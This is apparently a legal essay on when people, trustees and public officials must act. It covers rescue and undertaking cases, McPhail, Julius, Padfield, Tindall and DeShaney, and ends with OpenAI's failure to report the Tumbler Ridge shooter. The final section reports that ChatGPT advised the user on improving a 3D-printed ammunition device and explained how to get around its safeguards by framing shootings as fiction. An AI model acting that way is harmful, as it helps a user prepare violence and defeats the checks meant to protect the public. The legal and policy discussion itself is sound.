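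### When starting to help or watch creates a duty

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. In a 1964 California case that the *Tarasoff* court cited, a sheriff promised to warn a person before releasing a dangerous prisoner. He released the prisoner without warning the person, who died, and the court allowed a claim against him. Without the promise, the person might have moved away or asked someone else to watch for the release. People who trusted the United Nations' promise of a safe area at Srebrenica had a similar complaint.

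Under section 42 of the third Restatement, a person who undertakes to provide a service must take reasonable care if she knows, or should know, that the service reduces a risk of physical harm to the recipient. The duty arises only if her carelessness makes the risk greater than it would have been without the service, or if someone relies on her to take care. It applies whether or not she is paid. Schwartz and Appel object that this is broader than the old rule, which applied only if she should have recognised that the service was *necessary* for the recipient's protection.

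Section 43 extends the duty to third persons and adds another ground for it, taking over a duty that someone else already had. A community group that offers to clear the ice outside a shop takes on the shop's existing duty to pedestrians. If the group forgets, it may be liable to a pedestrian who slips, even if she had never heard of the offer.

A security firm that patrols a property can take on a duty to protect the people there. In a Minnesota case discussed in Cetient's *Bjerke v. Johnson*, a firm patrolled a parking garage under a contract with a hotel but had no explicit agreement with the garage's operator. The court held that by patrolling, the firm had undertaken the operator's duty to protect its customers. Someone who watches for danger can therefore acquire a duty to people even if she has promised them nothing.

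Suppose a company tells the tenants of a building that a guard watches the cameras in their garage all night, and some tenants stop walking to their cars in pairs. If the guard falls asleep and someone attacks one of them, she has a good argument that the company owed her a duty of care, because she relied on the guard. Now suppose the company installed the cameras only to settle disputes about damaged cars, and told the tenants so. The tenants have not relied on anyone to watch for attacks, and the cameras have not made attacks more likely. Installing the cameras would then not give the company a duty to have someone watching, although the company might have one for another reason, such as being the landlord.

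The duty is also one of reasonable care, so it does not guarantee anyone's safety. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a chapter of an open casebook, includes a New Hampshire case in which the court held that a landlord who volunteers to protect tenants from crime must do so with care, but only against foreseeable risks. For example, a landlord who puts a lock on the front door has not promised to prevent every crime in the building.

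Under section 44, someone who has taken charge of a helpless person may stop helping, but she must not leave him worse off than he was before she took charge. If he still appears to be in imminent danger of serious harm, she must also take reasonable care to address that danger before she leaves, for example by calling for help. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey and moved on probably never took charge of him. If one of them had told the others that she was dealing with it, and they had walked on as a result, she would have been in a much weaker legal position than people who never stopped.

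### Good Samaritan statutes

The rules about undertakings can make helping legally riskier than walking past. A rescuer who carelessly moves an injured man may have to compensate him, while a bystander who ignores him usually owes nothing. Good Samaritan statutes reduce this difference by protecting people who help in an emergency from some claims, typically unless they are grossly negligent. These statutes usually don't require anyone to help.

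Vermont unusually combines this protection with a duty. Someone who gives the reasonable assistance required by its general rescue statute is not liable for damages unless she was grossly negligent or expected payment. Other Vermont statutes protect people who help without imposing a duty to help. The law on defibrillators protects people who use them, but expressly creates no duty to act under the general rescue statute. The Vermont Legislature's *Hazardous materials accidents* protects people who help contain a chemical spill. It does not protect anyone whose conduct caused the spill, which fits the general rule that a person who creates a danger has a duty to deal with it.

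A Good Samaritan statute may lead more people to help by removing a reason not to. But it doesn't give an injured person a claim against someone who stood by. A legislature that wants to create that claim must do so separately.

### One person out of fifty

Each of the grounds for a duty helps to answer the old worry about singling out one of fifty people who might fail to rescue someone. All fifty may have been able to help, but usually only one or a few of them caused the danger, ran the machine, treated the patient or promised to keep watch. These grounds also give the court some idea of what the person should have done. For example, a store must stop its escalator, and a sheriff who promised a warning must give it.

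Criminal law can impose the same duty on everyone present. The German court could fine three customers for walking past the same man because each had committed a separate offence and the fines weren't meant to compensate for his death. Compensation is harder to divide among fifty bystanders, each of whom could argue that the man would have lived if any of the others had acted. This is a reason for tort law to impose duties on fewer people than criminal law does, but it is a weak reason when only one bystander was present. Bigan could not have relied on this argument if, as the widow alleged, he taunted Yania into the water.

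The third Restatement comes closest to treating ability as a source of duty in its rule about custodians. A custodian can have a duty to a person in her care if she has a superior ability to protect them. But she has this duty because she is the custodian, so a visitor with the same ability does not have it.

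## When must trustees and public officials use their powers?

The owner of a bicycle can give it away, and she owes nobody an explanation if she keeps it. A trustee, who holds property for the benefit of other people, may also have the legal power to give it away, but she has that power for their sake. They usually can't use it themselves, so they may get nothing if she ignores it. Ministers and police officers are in a similar position, because Parliament gives them powers to use for the public's benefit.

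In Hohfeld's terms, the trustee's power is the same kind as the bicycle owner's. But she holds it as part of an office, and judges have had to work out which duties come with that office.

### Trustees who must act and trustees who must consider acting

In 1941 Bertram Baden set up a fund for the staff of the company Matthew Hall and their relatives and dependants. Under the deed, the trustees "shall apply" the income in making grants "at their absolute discretion", but they did not have to spend all of it in any year. Baden died in 1960, and his executors argued that the deed was invalid and the money belonged to his estate. The case depended partly on whether the trustees had a trust power, which they had to use, or a mere power, which they could leave unused.

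The trial judge and most of the Court of Appeal thought it was a mere power. In *McPhail v Doulton* (1970), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously disagreed. Lord Hodson reasoned that the main clause was mandatory and that permission to carry money forward to a later year did not make it optional. Lord Wilberforce, who gave the leading speech, admitted that the distinction was a fine one. One reader of such a deed may see a duty to distribute the income with a power to hold some back, while another sees a power to distribute it with a duty to save the rest.

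The distinction matters most when trustees do nothing. If they have a trust power, the court will see that someone carries it out. Lord Wilberforce said the court may do this by appointing new trustees, having representatives of the beneficiaries draw up a scheme for sharing out the money, or directing the trustees to distribute it. If the trustees have a mere power, the court will not normally make them use it.

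Lord Hodson dissented on what a court can do in place of trustees who fail to act. Trustees may choose between beneficiaries without giving reasons, but a court needs a principle, and he thought the only one available was usually equal shares. Equal shares require a complete list of beneficiaries, so he considered a trust void if nobody could list the whole class. Lord Wilberforce replied that equal division was the last thing Baden wanted and would probably benefit nobody, since each share would be so small. The majority held that a trust of this kind is valid if one can say of any given person whether he belongs to the class. The ruling also means that a court can enforce a duty that its holder could perform in many different ways, by having someone else make the choice. This counters a common argument against duties to act, that nobody can enforce such a duty.

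A trustee with a mere power still has a duty to consider using it. Lord Wilberforce called it a "complete misdescription" to suppose that a court can control such a trustee only if he acts capriciously or outside his powers. In *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1981), Sir Robert Megarry said the trustee must consider from time to time whether to use the power, find out what sorts of people might benefit, and ask whether each grant is appropriate before making it. A law firm's note, *Rights Of A Discretionary Beneficiary And Liabilities Of The Trustee*, describes this as an active process in which the trustee must be informed.

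It is less clear how often a trustee must consider using her power. Studer (2016) recounts that in a 1953 case the judge first told trustees to consider their power "at all times" while the trust lasted, then relaxed this to "from time to time, I suppose".

The duty to consider using a power comes from the office a person holds. Suppose a will allows the dead man's sister to divide £50,000 among his nephews if she wishes, and gives her this power personally instead of as a trustee. She does not have to consider using it. If the will gives the same power to trustees, in the same words, they must consider whether to use it.

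A court can enforce the duty without taking over the decision. In *In re Manisty's Settlement*, a 1974 case about trustees with a very wide power, Templeman J said that the court could remove them or order them to consider using it, particularly if someone who might benefit had asked, but could not order them to pay.

The duty also applies to trustees who act without thinking. Studer describes a Wiltshire farmer who appointed family friends as trustees of a settlement he did not understand. They believed their only job was to do as he asked, and signed documents giving away the property whenever he requested it. In *Turner v Turner*, Mervyn Davies J held that these gifts were void because the trustees had never applied their minds to the choice. Courts have since been more cautious about trustees who considered a decision but did so poorly. Ashdown, in *The rule in Re Hastings-Bass*, explains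 that the Court of Appeal in *Pitt v Holt* (2011) based its control of such decisions on the trustee's duty to consider properly. Under that ruling, a poorly considered decision stands unless a court sets it aside.

When judges interfere with powers, they usually undo or restrain their use, but occasionally a court orders a trustee to act. Falcon Chambers' *The Law of Unintended Consequences* mentions *Klug v Klug* (1918), in which the court did so after a trustee refused to release money early to a beneficiary because the trustee thought her husband undesirable. The case suggests how a duty to consider using a power can become a duty to use it. If the only reason for refusing is a bad one, a trustee who decides on proper grounds can only decide to use the power.

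### Can "may" create a duty?

Statutes often give officials powers in permissive language. In the 1870s Frederick Julius, a parishioner of Clewer in Berkshire, complained to the Bishop of Oxford that the rector was wearing unauthorised vestments and departing from the prescribed Communion service. Under the Church Discipline Act 1840, "it shall be lawful" for a bishop to set up an inquiry on the application of "any party". The bishop declined, so Julius asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order commanding an official to perform a duty.

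The Court of Queen's Bench granted it. In March 1879, the Spectator article *The Clewer Case* called the judgment conclusive and predicted that half the country's administrative business would end if "it shall be lawful" always gave officials a choice. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and in *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford* (1880) the House of Lords sided with the bishop.

Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, held that the words "it shall be lawful" always make legal an act that would otherwise be unauthorised, and never impose a duty themselves. But something else may "couple the power with a duty", such as the nature of the act, its purpose, the conditions for doing it, or the position of the people it would benefit. Anyone who claims there is a duty must identify what creates it.

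The judges went through earlier cases in which courts had found a duty to use a power. The Lord Chancellor had power to start bankruptcy proceedings against a banker, and the banker's creditors had applied for them. Parish officers had power to levy a rate, and constables who had spent their own money on parish business needed the rate to get repaid. Courts had power to award costs to a plaintiff who was entitled to them. In each case, Lord Blackburn said, the power existed to give effect to somebody's legal right.

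The right Lord Blackburn had in mind existed before any duty to use the power. The constable had a right to his money, and the officers' power to raise a rate was the means of paying him. They had a duty to use the power because he had this right and it would be worth little without the power. The argument may look circular if the right is read as a right to have an official use a power, since anyone with that right is owed a duty by definition.

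Julius had no such right. Anyone could complain under the Act, even, as Lord Cairns pointed out, someone who had never been to England and was not a Christian. The offence might be trivial, or the clergyman might already have apologised and stopped. A bishop with no discretion would have to set up an inquiry anyway, and the costs could ruin an innocent man.

The court could have ordered the bishop to set up an inquiry or send the case to a higher church court only if he had a duty to act. The Lords found that he had a discretion, so the court could not order him to do either. Lord Cairns thought the House had no right even to examine the bishop's reasons. Lord Blackburn allowed that the bishop perhaps had a duty to hear and consider the complaint, but he had already done that.

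### Discretion must serve the statute's purpose

*Julius* left a large gap between a duty to act and a discretion that nobody could question. The House of Lords filled much of it in *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968). Dairy farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a marketing board, which fixed a price for each of eleven regions. Farmers in the South East, close to London, received 1.19 pence a gallon more than farmers in the far west. They thought the difference should be about three and a half pence because their milk was much cheaper to transport. The board had a fixed sum to spend, so paying them more meant paying other farmers less. Most board members represented the other regions, and the south-eastern farmers had argued for a larger difference for ten years without success.

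The Agricultural Marketing Act 1958 provided for a committee to investigate complaints "if the Minister in any case so directs". The minister refused to refer the farmers' complaint and claimed an "unfettered discretion". His officials had explained that if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect him to act on its report. He also thought the complaint raised wide issues and that the industry should govern itself.

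The farmers argued that he had to refer every genuine complaint. Lord Reid rejected this, because the minister might properly refuse one that was frivolous or that the committee had already considered. But he saw no reason why the choice should be between a duty to refer everything and a discretion without limits. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Parliament gives a minister discretion so that he will use it to promote the policy and objects of the Act.
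2. The Act forced farmers into a scheme that a majority could run at a minority's expense, and the investigation procedure was there to protect people who lost out.
3. The minister's reasons for refusing would take that protection away from exactly the sort of complaint it was for.
4. So he had not used his discretion lawfully.

Lord Reid added that the court could intervene even if a minister gave no reasons, provided the circumstances showed that the minister's refusal frustrated the Act.

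Lord Morris dissented. The minister had considered the complaint, and Lord Morris thought the belief that an industry should settle its own prices was a matter of policy, for which the minister answered to Parliament. This objection is serious because judges have to infer a statute's purpose from the statute as a whole, and a judge who infers too much can end up making the policy himself.

The House's order partly answers this worry. It required the minister only to consider the complaint according to law, not to refer it. Eight days after the judgment, the minister, Fred Peart, told Parliament that he was referring it (Hansard, 1968). The committee found for the farmers. In March 1969 Peart's successor, Cledwyn Hughes, said that he had carefully considered its findings (Hansard, 1969), but he declined to carry them out, so the farmers got no more for their milk despite winning their case.

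Hughes's refusal was consistent with Lord Reid's reading of the Act, under which a minister had to refuse if he thought that other public interests outweighed the farmers' grievance. But Lord Reid also said that if both the committee and the minister concluded that the board was acting against the public interest, the minister had a duty to act. The minister's discretion was therefore limited to judging where the public interest lay.

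### Why a statutory power doesn't make an authority liable

An order to reconsider is of little use to someone who has already been hurt. To get compensation for negligence, she must show that the authority owed *her* a duty of care, and English judges have mostly refused to infer that duty from a statutory power.

In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent*, decided in 1940, a very high tide broke a sea wall and flooded the claimants' land. A public board with power to repair the wall did the work so badly that the flood lasted 178 days, when competent workers could have ended it in 14. The House of Lords held that the board owed the claimants no damages for the other 164 days. The board had a duty not to make the flood worse, for instance by letting water into another field, but no duty to shorten a flood that would have lasted at least as long without the board's help.

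This puts an incompetent rescuer in the same position as an absent one. In 1997, the Court of Appeal applied the rule to three fires in *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council*. One fire brigade left without checking for further fires near the claimants' premises, and another ran short of water because it had not found enough working hydrants. Neither was liable. A third brigade was liable because it turned off a building's sprinklers, which let the fire spread.

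*Stovin v Wise* (1996) tested whether knowing about a danger made a difference. Norfolk County Council knew that a bank of earth blocked drivers' view at a junction where there had already been accidents. It had a statutory power to get the bank removed and had decided in principle to do the work, which would have cost under £1,000. But the landowner, British Rail, didn't reply to its letter, and the council let the matter drop. A car then pulled out of the junction and injured a motorcyclist.

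The House of Lords decided by three to two that the council was not liable. Lord Hoffmann held that a statutory power could create a duty of care only if, at a minimum, it was irrational not to use the power, so that the authority already had a public-law duty to act, and there were exceptional grounds for thinking that the statute's policy required compensation. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought the council was more than a bystander because it knew of the danger and Parliament had given it the means to remove it.

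Lord Hoffmann soon narrowed even this opening. In *Gorringe v Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council* (2004), a driver was seriously injured at a sharp crest where the word "slow", once painted on the road, had worn away. The Lords held that the council owed her no duty to repaint it. Lord Hoffmann now found it hard to imagine a duty of care based simply on an authority's failure, however irrational, to provide a benefit. Lord Rodger reasoned that once the paint had gone, the road was merely as it had been before the council chose to use its power.

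The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, restated the principles from these cases in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Early on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled his car into a ditch. He waved at passing vehicles to slow them down. Three police officers arrived, put out a "police slow" sign and swept up the debris. After an ambulance had taken Kendall away, they left and took the sign with them. About twenty minutes later, another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both drivers died.

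Tindall's widow sued the police. The courts had to assume that her account of the facts was true, and the Supreme Court still held that she had no claim. Its general argument was roughly this:

1. A public authority is liable in negligence only where a private person would be.
2. A private person generally has no duty to protect others from a danger that she did not create, however easily she could do so.
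3. A statutory power, or even a statutory duty, to protect the public is not an exception to that rule.
4. So the power does not give the authority a duty of care.

There are exceptions for someone who has taken on responsibility for the victim or controls the source of the danger, much as there are between private parties. Neither exception applied to the claim by Tindall's widow. The officers had controlled the scene of the first accident, but not the patch of ice, which was some distance away.

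Her better argument was that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if they had stayed away. The Court accepted the principle that an authority must take reasonable steps to help someone if it knows or ought to know that the person needs help and that it has put someone else off giving it. The Court also said that a judge had been wrong in 1997 to dismiss a claim that the coastguard had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to search the wrong area for a group of canoeists, four of whom died. But nothing suggested that the officers at the roadside knew, or should have known, that Kendall had been warning drivers.

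The first step of the argument is the most open to doubt. A private passer-by has no training or salary for the job, and other people don't assume that it is hers and leave it to her. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), Lord Toulson answered that when the public pays for a protective service, it doesn't follow that the public must also compensate people whom the service fails to protect from someone else. That is a reasonable argument about who should pay, but it doesn't show that the police in *Tindall* were free to leave, and the Supreme Court did not think they were. It called their failure "a serious dereliction of their public duty owed to society at large", and a disciplinary tribunal had found two of the officers guilty of misconduct and the third of gross misconduct. In Hohfeld's terms, the officers had a duty, but Tindall held no claim-right against them.

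### American courts and officials who do nothing

In the United States, the Supreme Court has made it harder to challenge an agency's refusal to use its powers. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to take enforcement action. It reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows best how to use its staff, that it does not coerce anyone by holding back, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

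Congress can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its responsibilities. *Heckler* and *Padfield* conflict less than they seem to, because the milk farmers were using a complaints procedure that Parliament had created for people like them, while the prisoners wanted a general regulator to choose a new target. But the judges in *Padfield* started by inferring limits from the purpose of the Act, whereas an American court reviewing non-enforcement usually looks for a more definite instruction.

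Even a mandatory instruction may be too general for a court to enforce. A federal statute requires the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain land without spoiling its suitability as wilderness. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), campaigners argued that the bureau was breaching this duty by letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah. Federal law allows courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld, but the Supreme Court unanimously limited this to discrete actions that the agency has a legal duty to take. If a statute requires an agency to issue regulations within six months, a court can order the agency to issue them, though it cannot dictate their content. But a court cannot order an agency simply to protect wilderness better. The justices worried that judges would otherwise have to supervise the agency's daily work.

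This is a narrower approach to enforcement than Lord Wilberforce took in *McPhail*. He would have let a court have a scheme drawn up when trustees failed to choose among many ways of dividing a fund. A trust is much easier to run than millions of acres of public land, which may justify some of the difference.

People whom the state failed to protect have also sued under the US Constitution. In the early 1980s social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received repeated reports that a man was beating his son, Joshua DeShaney. They took the boy into custody once and soon returned him. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The majority reasoned that the Constitution forbids the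 state to take away a person's life or liberty without due process but does not require it to protect him from other people. The state would have had a duty to protect Joshua if it had been holding him in custody, but knowing that he was in danger did not create one.

The majority added that returning Joshua had left him no worse off than if the county had never acted, which is the comparison English courts make in negligence. Justice Brennan disputed this because Wisconsin had told its citizens to report suspected abuse to the social workers and leave the rest to them, so when the social workers did nothing, nobody else was likely to step in. The UK Supreme Court's principle about putting off other helpers relies on similar reasoning, but it applies only if the authority knew, or should have known, that it was putting off a potential helper.

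*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) raised almost the reverse of the question in *Julius*, namely whether officials can have discretion under a law that says they "shall" act. Jessica Gonzales had a court order restraining her estranged husband, and in June 1999 he took their three daughters. She contacted the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly that evening, but they did not look for him. He murdered the girls and died in a gunfight outside the police station. Colorado law said that officers "shall" use every reasonable means to enforce such an order. Seven of the nine justices held that this wording did not make enforcement truly mandatory, given the long tradition of police discretion. They added that even a mandatory duty would not have given Gonzales a personal entitlement to enforcement that the Constitution protected.

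So a person can have a duty to act even where the text says "may", and some discretion even where it says "shall". The second part of the *Castle Rock* ruling resembles *Tindall* in that an official can have a duty to the public that no individual has a right to enforce.

### A duty to protect a particular life

The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to say that the state owes individuals protection. In the late 1980s a London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and harassed him and his family. The police knew of complaints about the teacher but never arrested him over them. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father, Ali. English courts dismissed the family's negligence claim.

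In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court held that the right to life sometimes requires the authorities to protect a person from someone else's crimes. They breach this duty if:

- they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, and
- they failed to take measures within the scope of their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid it.

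Under this test an official's powers help determine what she has to do, much as a state's influence did in the Bosnian genocide case. The duty itself comes from the victim's right to life and from what the authorities know. The Court deliberately kept the duty narrow, because police cannot predict everything people do and have to set priorities. The Osmans lost on this point because they could not show a moment when the police should have known that their lives were at real and immediate risk.

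*Michael* shows that police who delay using their powers could breach a duty to a victim in human rights law without breaching any in negligence. A woman in South Wales phoned the emergency number to report that her former partner had threatened to come back and kill her. The call should have brought officers within about five minutes, but someone logged it as less urgent. Fifteen minutes later she called again and screamed, and by the time the police arrived he had stabbed her to death. The Supreme Court dismissed the negligence claim by five votes to two but let the claim based on her right to life go to trial.

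### From no duty to a duty to act

These cases leave at least four answers to the question of what a person with a power has to do.

| Duty | Example | How the holder breaches it | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The sister with a personal power to divide £50,000 | She cannot breach it by doing nothing | Nothing |
| To consider | Trustees with a mere power | By ignoring the power | That they consider it, or that someone replace them |
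| To decide on proper grounds | The minister in *Padfield* | By refusing for reasons that defeat the Act's purpose | A fresh decision, made lawfully |
| To act | Baden's trustees, or parish officers who could repay a constable | By failing to act | The act itself, or a way for someone else to do it |

The same official can move from one row of the table to the next as the facts change. Suppose a statute meant to protect passengers allows an inspector to close an unsafe escalator. If she leaves a report of worn brakes unread, she has not considered using her power. If she reads it and does nothing because the operator is a friend, she has considered it on improper grounds. If the brakes have failed, people are riding the escalator, and she can find no proper reason to leave it open, closing it is the only lawful decision, even though the statute uses the word "may".

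After *Tindall*, an English court would probably not make the inspector pay damages to an injured passenger unless she had made the danger worse or taken on responsibility for his safety. Without either of those, she would have broken the law but not breached a duty of care to him.

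## Must an AI company report a user it judges dangerous?

Employees of a company that runs a chatbot sometimes read messages suggesting that a user may kill someone. The law often leaves them free to tell the police, though the company, unlike a trustee or an inspector, does not hold this power as part of an office. In June 2025, employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to decide whether to tell the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

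### Tumbler Ridge

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar. Software that scans conversations for misuse flagged her account after she described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. Van Dort recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees looked at the messages. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some of them thought she might commit real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI's policy was to alert police only if it saw signs of "credible and imminent planning". Its leaders decided that her messages did not meet this threshold. They banned the account but did not contact the police.

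Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the company discovered the second account only then.

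The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the 2025 decision ten days after the shooting, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. The journalist Laura Osman (2026) quotes the company's 26 February letter to them in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*. OpenAI wrote that under its new protocol it would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today, and promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and look harder for banned users who return. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" to the people affected. In the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The apology is weak evidence that OpenAI had breached a duty, since people also regret decisions they were entitled to make.

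It is hard to tell from outside what OpenAI changed. In the days before the letter, the company said its test was whether reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) summarises the company's April safety update as allowing staff to refer cases of imminent, credible danger. OpenAI had decided against a referral in 2025 under almost the same wording. Presumably its reviewers now interpret the words more broadly or also use other criteria.

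An imminence requirement can also miss violence that someone plans over months. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, so a reviewer who had predicted it exactly in June 2025 could still have concluded that it was not imminent.

### The lawsuits

Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She ordered their release on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives. She did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

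The plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's responses as well as OpenAI's silence. Corley described the chatbot's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases". The magazine *Mother Jones* reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer and had advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had explained how she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

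If those reports are accurate, OpenAI did more than learn of a danger, and a jury could find that ChatGPT added to the risk. American courts treat people whose own conduct created a risk much more strictly than bystanders. The plaintiffs might therefore win without persuading any court that an AI company must report a user only because it thinks she is dangerous.

### What the law permits and what it requires

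Van Dort, who writes for a law journal at the University of Minnesota, concludes that OpenAI did not break Canadian law by failing to report the user. She thinks the same would have been true under American law if the events had happened in the United States. Both countries allow companies to disclose information in an emergency but do not require it. The United States does require reports about child sexual abuse, and the European Union requires some companies to report threats to life.

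| Rule | Whom it covers | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, 18 USC 2702(b)(8) | Providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to the public | The provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | Permits disclosure to the government |
| US child protection law, 18 USC 2258A | The same two kinds of provider | The provider actually knows of apparent child sexual abuse material | Requires a report, but no search |
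| EU Digital Services Act, article 18 | Providers of hosting services, whatever their size | The provider becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Requires prompt notice to the authorities |
| Canada's private-sector privacy act, section 7(3)(e) | Organisations that handle personal information commercially | There is an emergency | Permits disclosure |

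The American statutes may not cover ChatGPT. Their categories predate chatbots, and Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to it. The child protection statute uses the same categories, so a chatbot not covered by one of these laws probably wouldn't be covered by the other.

If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, its emergency exception may not have permitted OpenAI to report the user in June 2025, because the exception depends on what the provider believes and the company had decided that the danger was not imminent. A legislature that wanted companies to report less urgent threats would then have to widen the permission as well as impose the duty. Otherwise the duty would require something that another statute forbids, as a duty to warn the stepfather would have done in the Texas psychiatrist's case. If the Act does not cover ChatGPT,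 it did not forbid disclosure, and OpenAI needed no exception. The Act does not give OpenAI a duty to tell the police on either reading.

The child protection statute shows how a legislature can impose a duty to report without a duty to search. Once a provider actually knows of child sexual abuse material, it must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Providers that fail to report face fines, which Van Dort puts at up to $850,000 for the largest. But the statute doesn't require providers to monitor accounts or look for the material, so a provider that never looks may never acquire the duty.

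OpenAI had already looked at Van Rootselaar's messages, so a similar rule for threats of violence could have applied to it. Such a rule would be harder to follow, because a reviewer who reads a violent scenario has to judge whether the user is writing a story, venting or planning an attack. Reviewers who find an abuse image usually don't have to predict what the user will do, since possessing the image is itself a crime.

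The European rule does require companies to make judgments of this kind. Article 18 applies to every hosting provider, meaning a company that stores information for its users at their request, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms. An AI company stores its users' conversations, but lawyers can argue about whether that makes a chatbot a hosting service. The article applies when information raises a suspicion that such a crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It doesn't require the crime to be imminent, so a covered company that waited for an imminent threat would be using a stricter test than the law allows.

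### Is an AI company like a therapist?

Giansante, writing for a Canadian internet law clinic, argues for a legal duty to report. Companies choose their own thresholds and face no legal consequences for setting them too high. Eby made the same objection to OpenAI's promises in February. Giansante points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat.

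Banks report their customers because statutes require it, so the comparison shows that a legislature could require AI companies to do the same, not that they already have to. Not all health professionals have to report dangerous patients, since Texas lets therapists tell the police about them but does not require it. Therapists are still a more useful comparison than banks, because the court in *Tarasoff* held that a therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient could create a duty to protect the patient's victim, even without a statute requiring it.

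Like a therapist, a chatbot company may be the only one a person has told what she is thinking of doing. But a therapist has usually met the patient and is trained to assess him. OpenAI's reviewers had only text to go on and were trained in the company's usage policies. The company also had little control over Van Rootselaar. It could close her account, which removed one source of help with an attack but also left OpenAI less able to notice if her plans became more definite.

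The campus police in *Tarasoff* had no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with the patient, so a judge who follows that reasoning will have to decide whether OpenAI was more like the therapists or the police. OpenAI provided a continuing service to an account-holder, which is a closer relationship than the police had with the patient, but it had not undertaken to treat or look after her.

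Even if AI companies are comparable to therapists, the company might not have had a duty in this case. California's later statute covers only serious threats against an identifiable victim, and press accounts of the June 2025 messages mention scenarios of gun violence but no threat against a particular person. If the messages contained nothing more specific, a therapist who heard the same things might not have been liable.

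The moral argument for reporting does not depend on any of this. Like the riders beside the stop button, OpenAI's staff had noticed a possible danger to other people's lives, and telling the police would have taken them little effort. But stopping the escalator would probably have harmed nobody, while a mistaken report can seriously harm the user. The small effort involved is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar. The evidence against her also had to be strong enough to justify sending the police to her door, and OpenAI's employees disagreed about whether it was.

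### The case against a duty to report

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between emails and chatbot conversations. The sociologist Mike Zajko noted that AI companies already hold vast amounts of sensitive information, and thought compulsory reporting would worsen existing privacy problems. Sharon Polsky, head of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far the state should be able to make private companies work on its behalf.

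These objections are strongest against a duty to search. They are weaker against a duty to report Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's software had already scanned her messages and its employees had read them. But a report would have exposed her thoughts to people who can arrest her, which is a more serious intrusion than exposing them to the company. A reporting duty might also lead cautious companies to read more of their users' conversations, even if the law did not require it.

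The evidence in a conversation is often weak as well. Zajko said that much of what people type could suggest some risk of harm, and that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it, including messages from people with mental health problems. If *Mother Jones* is right about the advice ChatGPT gave, reviewers can't safely ignore a violent scenario just because the user calls it fiction, but they also can't treat every crime writer as a suspect. Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so a company with a low threshold for reporting would mostly report people who were never going to hurt anyone.

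Two weeks after the shooting, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called a law requiring companies to report every possible suspicion "just not workable" (The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). The police do not have the capacity to deal with so many reports, many of which would concern behaviour that is not a problem. Canada considered some form of reporting requirement in 2021, she said, but did not act on it after significant pushback.

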